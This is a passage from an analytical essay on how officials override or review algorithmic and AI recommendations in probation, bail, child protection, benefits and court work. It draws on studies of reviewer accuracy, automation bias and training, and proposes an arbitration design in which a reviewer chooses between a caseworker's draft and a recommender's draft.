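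The discretionary overrides are a fairer test, and they did moderate harm. Officers had to explain these overrides, and their explanations suggest why they did harm. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, an earlier and smaller study by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, found that the most common reason was drug or alcohol problems. The form already measures these, as it does criminal history and employment, which officers also cited. An officer who raises someone's level because of a drug problem is counting that problem twice. Other reasons, such as electronic monitoring or unpaid fines, had more to do with how much work a person would create than with the risk of a new crime.

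Closer supervision could also explain the poorer predictions. People moved to a higher level are supervised more closely, which may have prevented some arrests and made correct overrides look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0 per cent under both the original and the new levels. That argument fails because both sets of levels describe the same people, so the overall rate had to be the same.

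The earlier study supports a better argument. People with overrides were arrested about as often as other people who had started at the same level. We would expect this if the officers' extra concern was unfounded and the extra supervision did little. It could also happen if the concern was justified and the supervision prevented just enough arrests to offset the higher risk, but that would be quite a coincidence.

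Cohen and colleagues describe a Canadian study of 3,646 people in which 144 of 237 overrides lowered the risk level, and the new levels still predicted less accurately than the old ones. Excessive caution therefore doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy either. In an Ohio study of 11,008 young people, overrides reduced accuracy, but not significantly. None of the studies Cohen and colleagues review found that overrides improved prediction.

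### Employment officers and judges who decide alone

In Sweden's public employment service, only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, though some of the others deviated from it to pursue other aims. The study compared individual caseworkers with the algorithm, and no reviewer chose between them.

The Swedish result counts against letting every caseworker override freely. It counts less strongly against arbitration, which needs a reviewer who can recognise the good deviations. If a fifth of caseworkers regularly improve on the algorithm, the reviewer would benefit from knowing who they are, but author-blind review prevents this. The office would also need enough checked cases from each caseworker to distinguish skill from luck.

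The evidence from bail decisions is more favourable to human judgment. In the Dane County trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues, showing the judge a recommendation did not significantly affect the judge's errors. The trial also indicated that the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its recommendation.

The algorithm differed from the judge mainly in being harsher. In the 943 decisions that the judge made without a recommendation, it would have demanded bail 106 more times than the judge did. How much this counts against the algorithm depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a crime by someone released. The trial also involved only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, so we know only that this judge was right to disregard much of the advice.

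Judges setting bail in Kentucky also decided alone, but they were less even-handed. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Albright (2019) found that these judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap. In Allegheny, by contrast, staff responded to the scores in much the same way whatever the child's race.

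Judges, too, catch some kinds of error better than others. Fogliato and colleagues describe research from Maryland, where court staff sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to disregard recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but they became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low. The Allegheny staff, by contrast, were best at noticing scores that were too low.

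### Information missing from the score

Whether a third person was involved does not explain why some of these overrides helped and others did not. Supervisors had to approve certain overrides in Allegheny and all overrides in federal probation, but the results in the two systems were very different. The Colorado teams did well without an arbitrator.

The information officials had explains more. Officials in Allegheny and Colorado saw the new allegation, which the Colorado score left out by design. Grimon and Mills think this omission helped because staff knew exactly what they could add. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services mentions similar research from another Colorado county, where staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources. Probation officers, by contrast, had filled in the form themselves, and many of their reasons for overriding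 repeated information already on it.

For the Danish parent with the sick child, a caseworker who has spoken to the child's doctor is in much the same position as the call screener, but a reviewer in arbitration usually learns about the conversation only if the caseworker wrote it down. Most of the successful overrides described here came from people who were closer to the facts than such a reviewer. An authority should therefore be careful about assuming that a head of office who reads two drafts would do as well as the Colorado teams. It could make this more likely by requiring caseworkers to list any facts in their draft that the recommender did not have, though such a list would probably reveal which draft was theirs.

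The officials' advantage also shrinks as the software improves. The software in these studies used simple statistics on database entries and could not read a caller's account. A current language model can read the allegation, the medical statements and the notes of the telephone call. To improve on its recommendation, an official would have to add information that nobody had written down or reason better about the same file.

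### Aims other than prediction

Some overrides look like mistakes only because the researcher and the official use different standards. Child-protection software predicts whether a court will remove a child from home, while staff have to decide whether the law permits an investigation and whether it would do any good. In Colorado, 30 per cent of the children with the highest score had already been the subject of an investigation in the previous year. Another investigation might achieve little, even if the score was accurate.

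The same applies to Haim and Vaithianathan's finding that the scores predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. Predicting removals was not the teams' job. Probation levels are supposed to reflect the risk of reoffending, so prediction is much closer to their purpose, and discretionary overrides of them are harder to justify.

Benefit decisions are different again, because the question is usually whether the applicant meets a legal condition now. If a child qualifies for support today, a municipality should not refuse it because it expects the child to recover next year. In principle this makes overrides easier to judge, since the recommender, the caseworker and the reviewer all have to answer the same question. But an official can still override a recommendation for another reason, such as protecting the budget or sparing a family a harsh result, and present the decision as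 a view about the illness. To tell these overrides from corrections, an office would have to make reviewers name the fact or rule they think the rejected draft got wrong.

### Effort and blame

Officials may also avoid the choice that takes more work. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that some screeners said in interviews that they felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. The supervisor approval rule adds to that work only when a screener does not want to investigate a high-risk family. A county that fears missing an abused child may have good reason to make that choice harder, but it should then expect some needless investigations and not attribute them all to automation bias.

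Blame can have the same effect without any formal rule. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), Albright compares bail decisions in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public criticism. If the algorithm had recommended release, people place part of the blame on it, and the judge faces less criticism. Lenient recommendations therefore made judges more lenient, apart from any effect of what judges learned from them about the defendant.

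Probation officers may have faced the reverse situation. If someone at the lowest level commits a serious crime, people will ask why the officer did not supervise that person more closely, but hardly anyone will complain about a person who was supervised too closely and stayed out of trouble. This would explain why officers lowered almost nobody's level, and why a second signature did not restrain them, since the supervisory officer would share the blame. Cohen and colleagues' data cannot confirm this explanation, but it fits the pattern better than the idea that the form underestimated the risk of nearly everyone it misjudged.

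In an ordinary override, the official has to do more work to disagree with the algorithm than to agree. Arbitration avoids this because the caseworker has already written a draft, which takes no longer to sign than the algorithm's. An authority could easily lose this advantage, for example by requiring written reasons only from reviewers who reject the algorithm's draft. Requiring the same reasons for either choice would preserve it.

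Even if accepting and rejecting the recommender's draft took equal effort, the reviewer would still be blamed more for one mistake than the other. Suppose a reviewer dreads wrongly rejecting the draft three times as much as wrongly accepting it. If the reviewer thinks the caseworker is right with probability p, the expected loss is 3(1 − p) from rejecting the draft and p from accepting it. The reviewer will side with the caseworker only if p is above 75 per cent, whereas a reviewer who dreaded both mistakes equally would do so whenever p was above 50 per cent.

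In the first hypothetical office, with 160 disputes, an impartial reviewer with a selection accuracy of 75 per cent sides with the caseworker 70 times and is right in 45 of them. Suppose a fearful reviewer of the same ability sides with the caseworker only when more than 75 per cent sure, which happens in 25 of those 70 disputes, and is right in 20 of the 25. This reviewer adds 15 correct decisions to what the recommender would achieve alone, instead of 20. Accuracy falls only slightly, because the overrides given up were close calls. But overrides fall from 70 to 25, which a manager could easily mistake for carelessness. Training the reviewer to check drafts more thoroughly would not help much, because the reviewer has already read them and is afraid to act on what they show.

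## How well reviewers catch errors

To catch an error, an official must notice that a decision is wrong and know what the right one would have been. An official who is given a single draft to sign depends heavily on noticing the error. If the recommender drafts a refusal for the parent of the sick child and nothing in the letter looks odd, the official will probably sign it. In arbitration, the official also sees a second letter granting the support, which shows that one of the two must be wrong, and then has to know which.

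In the first hypothetical office, the recommender is wrong in 12 per cent of all cases but in 37.5 per cent (60 of 160) of those where the caseworker disagrees with it, so a disagreement is a useful warning. But only half of the recommender's errors lead to a disagreement. In the other 60, the caseworker makes the same mistake, and their agreement makes the wrong decision look sound.

### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

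Experienced officials often disagree even when they see the same facts at the same time. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, reports a randomised trial at the health department for Seattle and King County. Half of the food-safety inspectors were assigned to 16 weeks of peer review. One day a week, each visited restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored health-code violations separately and then compared scores. The group also met weekly to discuss the differences, and the department wrote guidance on the rules that caused the most confusion. The other inspectors worked as before.

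The pairs of inspectors disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Ho and Elias (2019) add in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that inspectors cited major items differently even when they agreed about the risks from the food, so much of the disagreement was about what counts as a violation. Ho describes two inspectors who saw restaurant staff make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and could not agree whether to cite it. Officials who disagree about whether a child's illness is "serious" have much the same problem.

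Peer review also raised the number of violations inspectors recorded when working alone, by 17 to 19 per cent across more than 28,000 ordinary inspections. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so the differences between inspectors narrowed, though they remained substantial. The county later extended peer review to all its inspectors.

Some of the extra violations were probably ones that inspectors used to miss. Ray Solis, an inspector with 18 years' experience, routinely asked deli managers to take their meat slicers apart, because a slicer that looked spotless but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak a year earlier. Three colleagues mentioned what they had learned from working with him. Someone who doesn't know where to look won't notice this kind of error, even if they read the rules carefully.

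But the trial counted citations, and nobody established which were correct. Citation counts can also change even if conditions in kitchens stay the same. After the county began displaying restaurant ratings, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, and Ho and Elias think the ratings had made them more lenient. The trial also combined joint visits with meetings, training and written guidance, so it cannot show which of these helped. The trial is good evidence that comparing independent judgments exposes disagreement and teaches people something. But no senior official chose between the two inspectors' scores, so it does not measure how well a third person would settle the dispute.

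Noticing errors also takes energy. *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (Food Safety News, 2018) describes data in which inspectors recorded an average of 2.4 violations per visit, and fewer at each successive visit in a day. The researchers attributed the decline to fatigue, since an inspector has to document each violation and sometimes defend it to the owner. Familiarity may matter too. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) reports raw data from Florida in which inspectors who were new to a restaurant tended to report 27 per cent more violations. A head of office who has signed the same caseworker's drafts for ten years may miss errors for both reasons when reading the last drafts of the day.

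### Expert lawyers whose review made no difference

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals is a more discouraging example. The board decides veterans' appeals about disability compensation and other benefits. In 1998 it set up a programme in which full-time staff lawyers reviewed a random sample of its judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before the board issued it.

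Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used the random selection as a natural experiment. The programme reviewed 5 to 10 per cent of drafts, and the researchers had data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. If the lawyers were removing errors, veterans should have appealed less often against reviewed decisions, or the court above the board should have sent fewer of them back. Review had no appreciable effect on either. The small share of drafts reviewed does not explain this result, because the researchers compared reviewed cases with unreviewed ones.

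The reviewing lawyers were experienced, and *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, calls them an elite squadron. Yet when they found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court still sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Over the same years, the board told Congress that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate.

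The three-quarters figure makes the decisions look worse than they were. Like the Danish appeal figures, it covers only decisions that somebody challenged, and a case sent back is not necessarily one the veteran should have won. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from Congress's audit office, found that the court often sent cases back because the board had not explained its findings adequately. But one of the programme's stated aims was to reduce the number of cases sent back, so the lawyers should have been looking for weak explanations.

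The lawyers may well have noticed the errors they didn't report. Every error they reported lowered the accuracy rate that the board showed Congress, and the researchers conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. GAO reports that in 2023 reviewers looked only for "undebatable" errors, out of respect for the judges' discretion, and that a majority of the review team and its chief had to agree before anyone could send the judge a memo, which the judge could ignore. A lawyer who thought an explanation was weak but could imagine a colleague defending it therefore had nothing to report. Nobody knows how many such doubts the lawyers had, so the study cannot distinguish errors they missed from errors they noticed but didn't act on.

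David Ames, one of the researchers and a former head of the review office, said he had come to suspect that its work was not helping veterans. The board has since tightened the procedure a little. In June 2024 its officials told GAO that judges now had to say in writing whether they accepted the feedback and were addressing the error. A bill introduced in Congress would require the board to ensure, as far as practicable, that errors found in review are corrected by a set point.

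A reviewer in arbitration has more power than these lawyers because the reviewer signs the decision, and cannot defer to both drafts when they conflict. But an office could easily recreate the board's problem by telling reviewers to keep the recommender's draft unless it contains an undebatable error. Whether a child's illness is serious is nearly always debatable, so these reviewers would sign almost everything the recommender wrote. If the authority also published the acceptance rate as a measure of accuracy, it would reward reviewers for accepting drafts.

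Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, want reviewers who know the field, have their colleagues' respect and are willing to judge independently. They also warn that a very strict standard of review may just replace the original official's judgment with the reviewer's in cases where reasonable people differ. An auditor can avoid this by leaving close cases alone, but in arbitration those cases most need a decision, so the reviewer's own view will often settle them.

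### Four minutes a file

Reviewers also miss errors because they have too little time to find them. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can give the plaintiff a default judgment, and nobody on the other side points out mistakes. Each year the Los Angeles court sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages about 55 pages.

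Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases that companies that buy old debts had won. Of these, 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10 per cent the plaintiff had asked for too much money, and 32 per cent contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none for failing the audited requirements, although 6 had defects serious enough for rejection.

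The researchers then asked law students to review cases from the same collection. The students had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Those working without AI rejected 8 of the 11 cases with disqualifying defects. They were much less experienced than the court's staff, so time and the checklist probably explain much of the difference. But they also wrongly rejected 18 per cent of the cases without such defects. Some of their success came from being more willing to reject cases in general, and a court or benefits office that did the same would harm people whose cases had no such defects.

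### When the advice is wrong

Early experiments in public administration mainly tested whether officials trust machines too much. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands, the last of them with civil servants. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with contradicting evidence. They were no more likely to follow the advice when it came from the algorithm. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group, a tendency called selective adherence. The civil servants did not show this tendency, but they took part soon after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits and may have been unusually alert to this kind of bias.

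This was reassuring only on a narrow point, because people who trust an algorithm no more than an expert may still trust both too much. The experiments also did not measure how much wrong advice harms people who could have answered correctly alone. Later work has found that this harm can be large.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. The caseworkers cover many programmes and do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49 per cent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy for each person, from 53 to 100 per cent.

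| Accuracy of the chatbot | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53 to 73% | 57% |
| 80 to 93% | 73% |
| 96 to 100% | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points. But the gains levelled off, and once the chatbots were about 80 per cent accurate, caseworkers scored lower than they would have by accepting every suggestion. With a perfect chatbot, they still got 35 per cent of the hard questions wrong. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau".

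Wrong suggestions from a chatbot made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions for which some participants had seen a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot answered 38 per cent correctly. A correct suggestion raised that to 73 per cent, and a wrong one lowered it to 18.5 per cent. On the easy questions, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from 75 per cent to about 30 per cent, though only four of the 35 questions were easy. Many people who could have answered correctly gave a wrong answer because a chatbot suggested it.

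These figures allow a rough estimate of how well the caseworkers chose between their own answer and the chatbot's, assuming that a correct suggestion never misled anyone and a wrong one never helped. Of the 62 per cent who would have been wrong alone, 35, or about 56 per cent of that group, gave the right answer when the suggestion was correct. Of the 38 per cent who would have been right alone, only 18.5, or about 49 per cent, stayed right when the suggestion was wrong. A reviewer with rates like these would have a selection accuracy of about one half, no better than chance, and would make the first hypothetical office perform worse than its recommender alone.

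The caseworkers both rejected good advice and accepted bad advice because they could not tell the two apart. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.04 with its real accuracy, and they followed its suggestions about equally often whether the chatbot was good or bad. More years of experience made little difference.

However, the study made it hard to check an answer. The researchers asked participants not to use search engines, chatbots or other outside help, so a caseworker who doubted a suggestion could not look up the rule. A reviewer in a benefits office would have the file and the law at hand. The participants also spent only about 37 seconds on a typical question, and 37 per cent failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the instructions. Gosciak and colleagues kept those who failed in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too.

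### When people can check the source

In the default-judgment experiment, people did much better at catching AI mistakes. Worledge and colleagues gave some of their 66 law students an assistant that marked whether each legal requirement was met and quoted the lines or tables it relied on, which students could check by opening the original page. Students using it were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and worked 25.9 per cent faster.

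Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes. On some requirements, however, they accepted a mistake that students without it avoided. Overall, they gained more from accepting its correct recommendations than they lost from accepting its mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, they were also one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

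The citations probably explain much of the contrast with the benefits experiment. A reviewer needs a long time to find the date of somebody's last payment in 55 pages, but only a few seconds to check a date that the assistant has already found. Accuracy improved most on requirements of this kind. It barely changed on whether the plaintiff had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, where the reviewer already knows which pages to compare.

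A quotation helps less when the dispute is about judgment. The recommender and the caseworker could both accurately quote a doctor's statement that the child tires easily, in support of opposite conclusions. The reviewer would still have to decide whether tiring easily makes the illness serious. The Los Angeles results are therefore most encouraging for arbitrating disputes over recorded facts. Even there, the researchers' annotators agreed with one another only 88 per cent of the time on the last payment date and the time limit, so a few of the "mistakes" may have been defensible.

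### Two answers from one model

In both experiments, a person received advice from one source. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* includes a condition closer to choosing between two results. Before answering each question, participants read the two most likely answers from a model, GPT-5-mini, with a short explanation of each. The researchers used this "top-2" method on questions where the model was least confident. On the 122 test questions, it raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's own 37.7.

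Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could easily have been chance. The researchers treat this difference as a sign of over-reliance, which is plausible. But it is weaker evidence than the losses in the benefits experiment, because here people did not become less accurate when the model was wrong. They may have had no better information to go on.

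Participants also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The same bias could affect arbitration, because the reviewer has to read one draft before the other. An office could randomise the order so that neither drafter always benefits, but this would only spread the errors evenly, and the parent's support may still depend on which letter the reviewer saw first.

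The condition still differs from arbitration in important ways. Both answers came from the same model, which rated one as more likely, whereas in arbitration the caseworker and the recommender would each supply their own top answer. Participants could also reject both answers and give a third. They were members of the public recruited online, and they answered questions in fields such as advanced science and deception detection, so an official who knows the law might choose much better.

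### Who decides first

The studies put people in very different positions, and these affect how far each result applies to a reviewer:

| Study | What people saw before deciding | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, restaurant inspections | The kitchen, but no other opinion | Two separate judgments, compared afterwards |
| Ho and colleagues, veterans' appeals | One judge's draft | Checking a single draft |
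| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Advice from one source and conflicting evidence | A person with one adviser |
| Gosciak and colleagues | One chatbot suggestion | A person with one adviser |
| Worledge and colleagues | The file and one recommendation with citations | A person with one adviser |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Two answers from one model | Choosing between two answers, with a third allowed |

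None of these studies has a reviewer choose between an algorithm's decision and a caseworker's, and none directly compares different orders. But they give good reason to keep the caseworker from seeing the recommendation before deciding. Suppose caseworkers in the first office see it and, when they would have disagreed, adopt it half the time, whether or not it is right. The benefits experiment suggests a rate of about half.

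Of the 100 cases in which only the recommender would have been right, both are now right in 50. Of the 60 in which only the caseworker would have been right, both are now wrong in 30. The caseworkers' own accuracy rises from 84 to 86 per cent, so a manager would think the change had worked. But the reviewer now sees only 80 disputes and, with a selection accuracy of 75 per cent, brings the office to 89 per cent overall, down from 90. This halves the gain from arbitration, because the caseworkers have adopted 30 of the recommender's mistakes and those cases no longer reach the reviewer as disputes.

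Committing to an answer before seeing the algorithm's protects that answer from this kind of influence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the screen made them think before accepting it, for example by asking for their own answer first. But people who have committed themselves may defend a mistake, as some of the workers in Almog's experiment seem to have done. A caseworker's stubbornness matters less in arbitration, because somebody else makes the final choice.

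The reviewer could also read the file and write down an outcome before opening either draft, which would guard against favouring the first draft. If only two outcomes are possible and the drafts disagree, the reviewer's answer will match one of them. The reviewer's selection accuracy then starts out equal to their own accuracy on disputed cases, which are likely to be harder than average, and improves only if the drafts show them something they had missed. But if reaching an outcome takes two hours, as it does for the caseworkers in the earlier example, doing this for the 160 disputes would add 320 hours per 1,000 cases.

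Reviewing only the disputed cases would leave the 60 shared mistakes uncorrected. To find them, the reviewer would also have to decide some cases in which the drafts agree, without being told that they agree. In about 7 of every 100 such cases, both drafts would be wrong. A reviewer who was right 90 per cent of the time, regardless of what the drafters had decided, would disagree with the drafts in about 6 of those 7 cases, but also in about 9 of the 93 where both drafts were right. The reviewer would therefore be wrong in more than half of these disagreements, so somebody would have to look at each case again before changing the decision.

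## The skills the role needs, and where they come from

A reviewer can do very little of the job from the two letters alone. In the earlier example, the recommender's refusal was based on children with the same diagnosis who managed in day care, while the caseworker granted support, say 20 hours a week, because of this child's infections.

### What the parent's case demands

The reviewer needs to know the law well enough to see where the letters differ. The diagnosis and the expectation that the illness will last for years are the same in both, but the letters reach different conclusions about whether it is serious, which depends on how it affects this child's daily life. The reviewer also needs to know past practice, because the refusal is based on earlier cases. Someone who remembers that the children in those cases rarely caught infections will see that they are a poor comparison.

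Both letters may also fail to establish the same fact, such as when the parent would otherwise be at work. Ankestyrelsen found this gap in the case of the autistic child. Comparing the letters won't reveal a gap they share, so the reviewer has to know what a complete file contains.

The reasons given for a decision can be accurate without supporting it. A caseworker might correctly quote a consultant who recommends home care, but such advice was not enough in the case of the premature baby. The reviewer has to check what the consultant wrote and then whether the conclusion follows from it.

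The reviewer benefits from knowing how each drafter tends to err. A recommender trained on old decisions may miss a change in medical knowledge, and a caseworker who has met the family may be swayed by sympathy. In author-blind review, the reviewer can still check both letters for both kinds of mistake. This knowledge should come from checked cases, because the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was.

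Sometimes the right decision differs from the office's earlier ones. If new research shows that these infections do lasting harm, the reviewer should grant the support and tell colleagues, so that the next family gets the same treatment. But an official who makes an exception for every moving case will treat similar families differently. Knowing past practice well can also make it harder to see when that practice should change.

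Both drafts may be wrong, for example if the right number of hours is 12. The reviewer then has to write a third decision, which takes a caseworker's skill. If the file doesn't support any answer, the reviewer has to recognise that and send the file back.

### Conditions the office has to provide

A reviewer with all these skills also needs enough time, which the Los Angeles court attorneys, with four minutes a file, did not have. They need the whole file, since without the medical statements there is little to judge except the writing. They must have the authority to reject either draft, unlike the lawyers at the veterans' board, who could only send the judge a memo. And disagreeing must not count against them, either in a formal target or in their colleagues' opinion.

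Recent frameworks of human oversight contain most of this list. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, people need the right information and must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, expertise, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and the intervention must be feasible with the time and resources available. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an older scheme by Sterz and colleagues, in which overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge, control over their own conduct (they must not be exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly.

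The frameworks suggest adding tiredness and boredom to the list, because a conscientious expert may still miss things in the last file of the day. They also suggest adding coordination between the people involved. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse. An office that uses arbitration could have the same problem if the caseworker drafts carelessly because a reviewer will look at the case, and the reviewer assumes that two matching drafts must be right.

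Both frameworks are about overseeing an AI system, so they barely cover the caseworker's mistakes, which matter just as much in arbitration. They also come from theory and discussion among specialists. Their overlap with the list makes it less likely that the list is missing something obvious, but nobody has shown that reviewers who meet all the requirements choose better.

### Whether experience supplies the skills

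In a study of tutoring, people with relevant experience used an AI's advice less well than people without that experience. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Praise counted as effective if it was specific and credited the student's effort rather than ability. Participants judged some responses without help and others with GPT-4's verdict shown. The researchers chose the cases so that GPT-4 was right 80 per cent of the time.

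The results below are for the version that showed the AI's verdict without an explanation. The last two rows are calculated from the published error rates.

| | Trained tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was wrong, per 100 responses | 6.8 of 20 | 4.9 of 20 |
| Wrong when the AI was right, per 100 responses | 16.5 of 80 | 10.7 of 80 |

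The tutors avoided more of the AI's mistakes than the novices did, but they were wrong more often when the AI was right. Both groups would have scored higher if they had accepted every AI verdict. Chen and colleagues conclude that novices rely on AI too much and experts too little.

But the tutors were hardly experts. Their average age was 22, and without AI they did no better than the others, who had just received the same short training. A typical judgment took between 6 and 12 seconds. The study is therefore weak evidence about a head of office with twenty years of casework, but it suggests that people who regard a task as their own may reject advice more readily without being any better at telling when it is wrong. An authority should test candidates for the reviewer job on disputes whose answers it has already checked, rather than rely on their seniority.

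Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a more realistic task. The participants had 30 minutes to work with an AI agent on a data-science problem that the company had used in hiring. They had to predict which employees would leave, but the data did not record who had left, as noted in the instructions. Without intervention, the agent would invent a substitute for leaving from certain columns of the data and then "predict" it from the same columns. The resulting model seemed very accurate but was circular.

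Fifteen participants produced a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of the 11 people who produced them noticed it, including four experts. Only two participants noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists. When asked about their own work, experts scored 51 per cent on average and novices 22 per cent, but three of the eight experts scored zero. The experts with little understanding had left most of the work to the agent.

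Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. More than half caught most of the faults visible in the text itself. But nobody caught that one passage explained what a negative correlation would mean, although the reported correlations were practically zero. To notice this, a reader had to compare the text with the numbers behind it.

Everyone in the study worked on one problem at one company, and the researchers measured expertise by asking people about their skills. The task normally allowed several days, so the error rates would probably not carry over to a benefits office. But the difficulty of checking a claim against its evidence probably would, since a well-written letter can misstate a medical report just as easily. A second draft doesn't necessarily help, because if we picked two of the 15 models at random, both would be circular about half the time.

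The study also gives a reason not to judge how thoroughly reviewers check by asking them. Seven of the 12 novices stayed less involved than they had said they would, and none stayed more involved. Participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI were also more confident in the result, though their work was no better.

Experience in law has mixed effects as well. Posner and Saran found that judges were more willing than students to depart from precedent, but not always for legal reasons. In a study by Gosciak and colleagues, extra years of experience barely changed how caseworkers used a chatbot.

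This may be partly because officials seldom find out whether they were right. A participant in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of American public defenders, said that law students learn from clients' feedback, which is sometimes subtle. A reviewer in a benefits office gets much less feedback, because appeals are slow and often don't settle who was right. Gaube and colleagues recommend giving overseers feedback on past outcomes to improve their judgment. An office could do this by having a panel decide a sample of disputes and then showing reviewers which ones they got wrong.

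### Slipping back into the old job

Reviewers who used to be caseworkers may be tempted to decide every case from scratch. Faas and colleagues saw this tendency in four workshops with 12 people who had experience grading university work in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started grading each answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's.

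They found this slow and frustrating. One participant blamed the layout, which looked so much like an ordinary pile of exams that participants fell back on old habits. Others wanted to know more about how the AI worked and where it was weak. On reflection, the groups preferred to check only some answers, such as those with full marks or no marks and those where a student had narrowly failed. Two groups left the accept and reject buttons out of their own designs so that overseers wouldn't feel they had to judge every answer.

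Only part of this applies to arbitration. Somebody checking a batch of exams can sample them, but a reviewer has to sign a decision for every parent. Deciding a disputed case from scratch may be worth the extra hours. The workshops did not measure how many mistakes people caught, so they cannot show that regrading worked worse than sampling. The participants were aged 20 to 32, and many were still students.

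The confusion about the role is more likely to carry over. An office that gives a former caseworker only two draft letters and a file has not explained the job. It could tell reviewers to start where the drafts differ, read the evidence on that point, and then go through a short list of facts that every decision needs. That would take less time than deciding the whole case again and might still reveal a gap in both drafts.

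One participant in the workshops felt bad about lowering students' marks, because the students would have kept the points if nobody had intervened. A reviewer who chooses a refusal over a grant might feel the same, knowing that the rejected letter would have given the family money. A reviewer who feels this guilt strongly may lean towards granting support without noticing.

### What training changed in Pakistan's courts

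The best evidence on training officials to use AI comes from a very large trial in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built an assistant called JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites the passages it uses. The trial covered 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, and randomly assigned them to three groups:

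| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in its use | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| The general course only | 182 | – | – |

The training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against the sources because it might invent citations. Judges who received this training used the tool far more than those who only had access to it.

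Training also moved judges towards using the assistant to improve their own text and summarise documents, and away from asking it open legal questions, where errors are more likely and answers take longer to check. Even so, in about a fifth of all prompts, judges asked the assistant to do substantial parts of their work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning. A reviewer with such an assistant could ask it which of two drafts is correct, and it might well make the same mistakes as the recommender.

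Courts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. In a district with the median share of trained judges, about 20 per cent, the increase was 6.3 per cent, or roughly 1,848 cases a year. The rate of appeals did not rise. An AI model compared opinions written before and after the trial began. By its ratings, the trained judges' opinions improved more than the control group's. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's ratings about as often as they agreed with each other.

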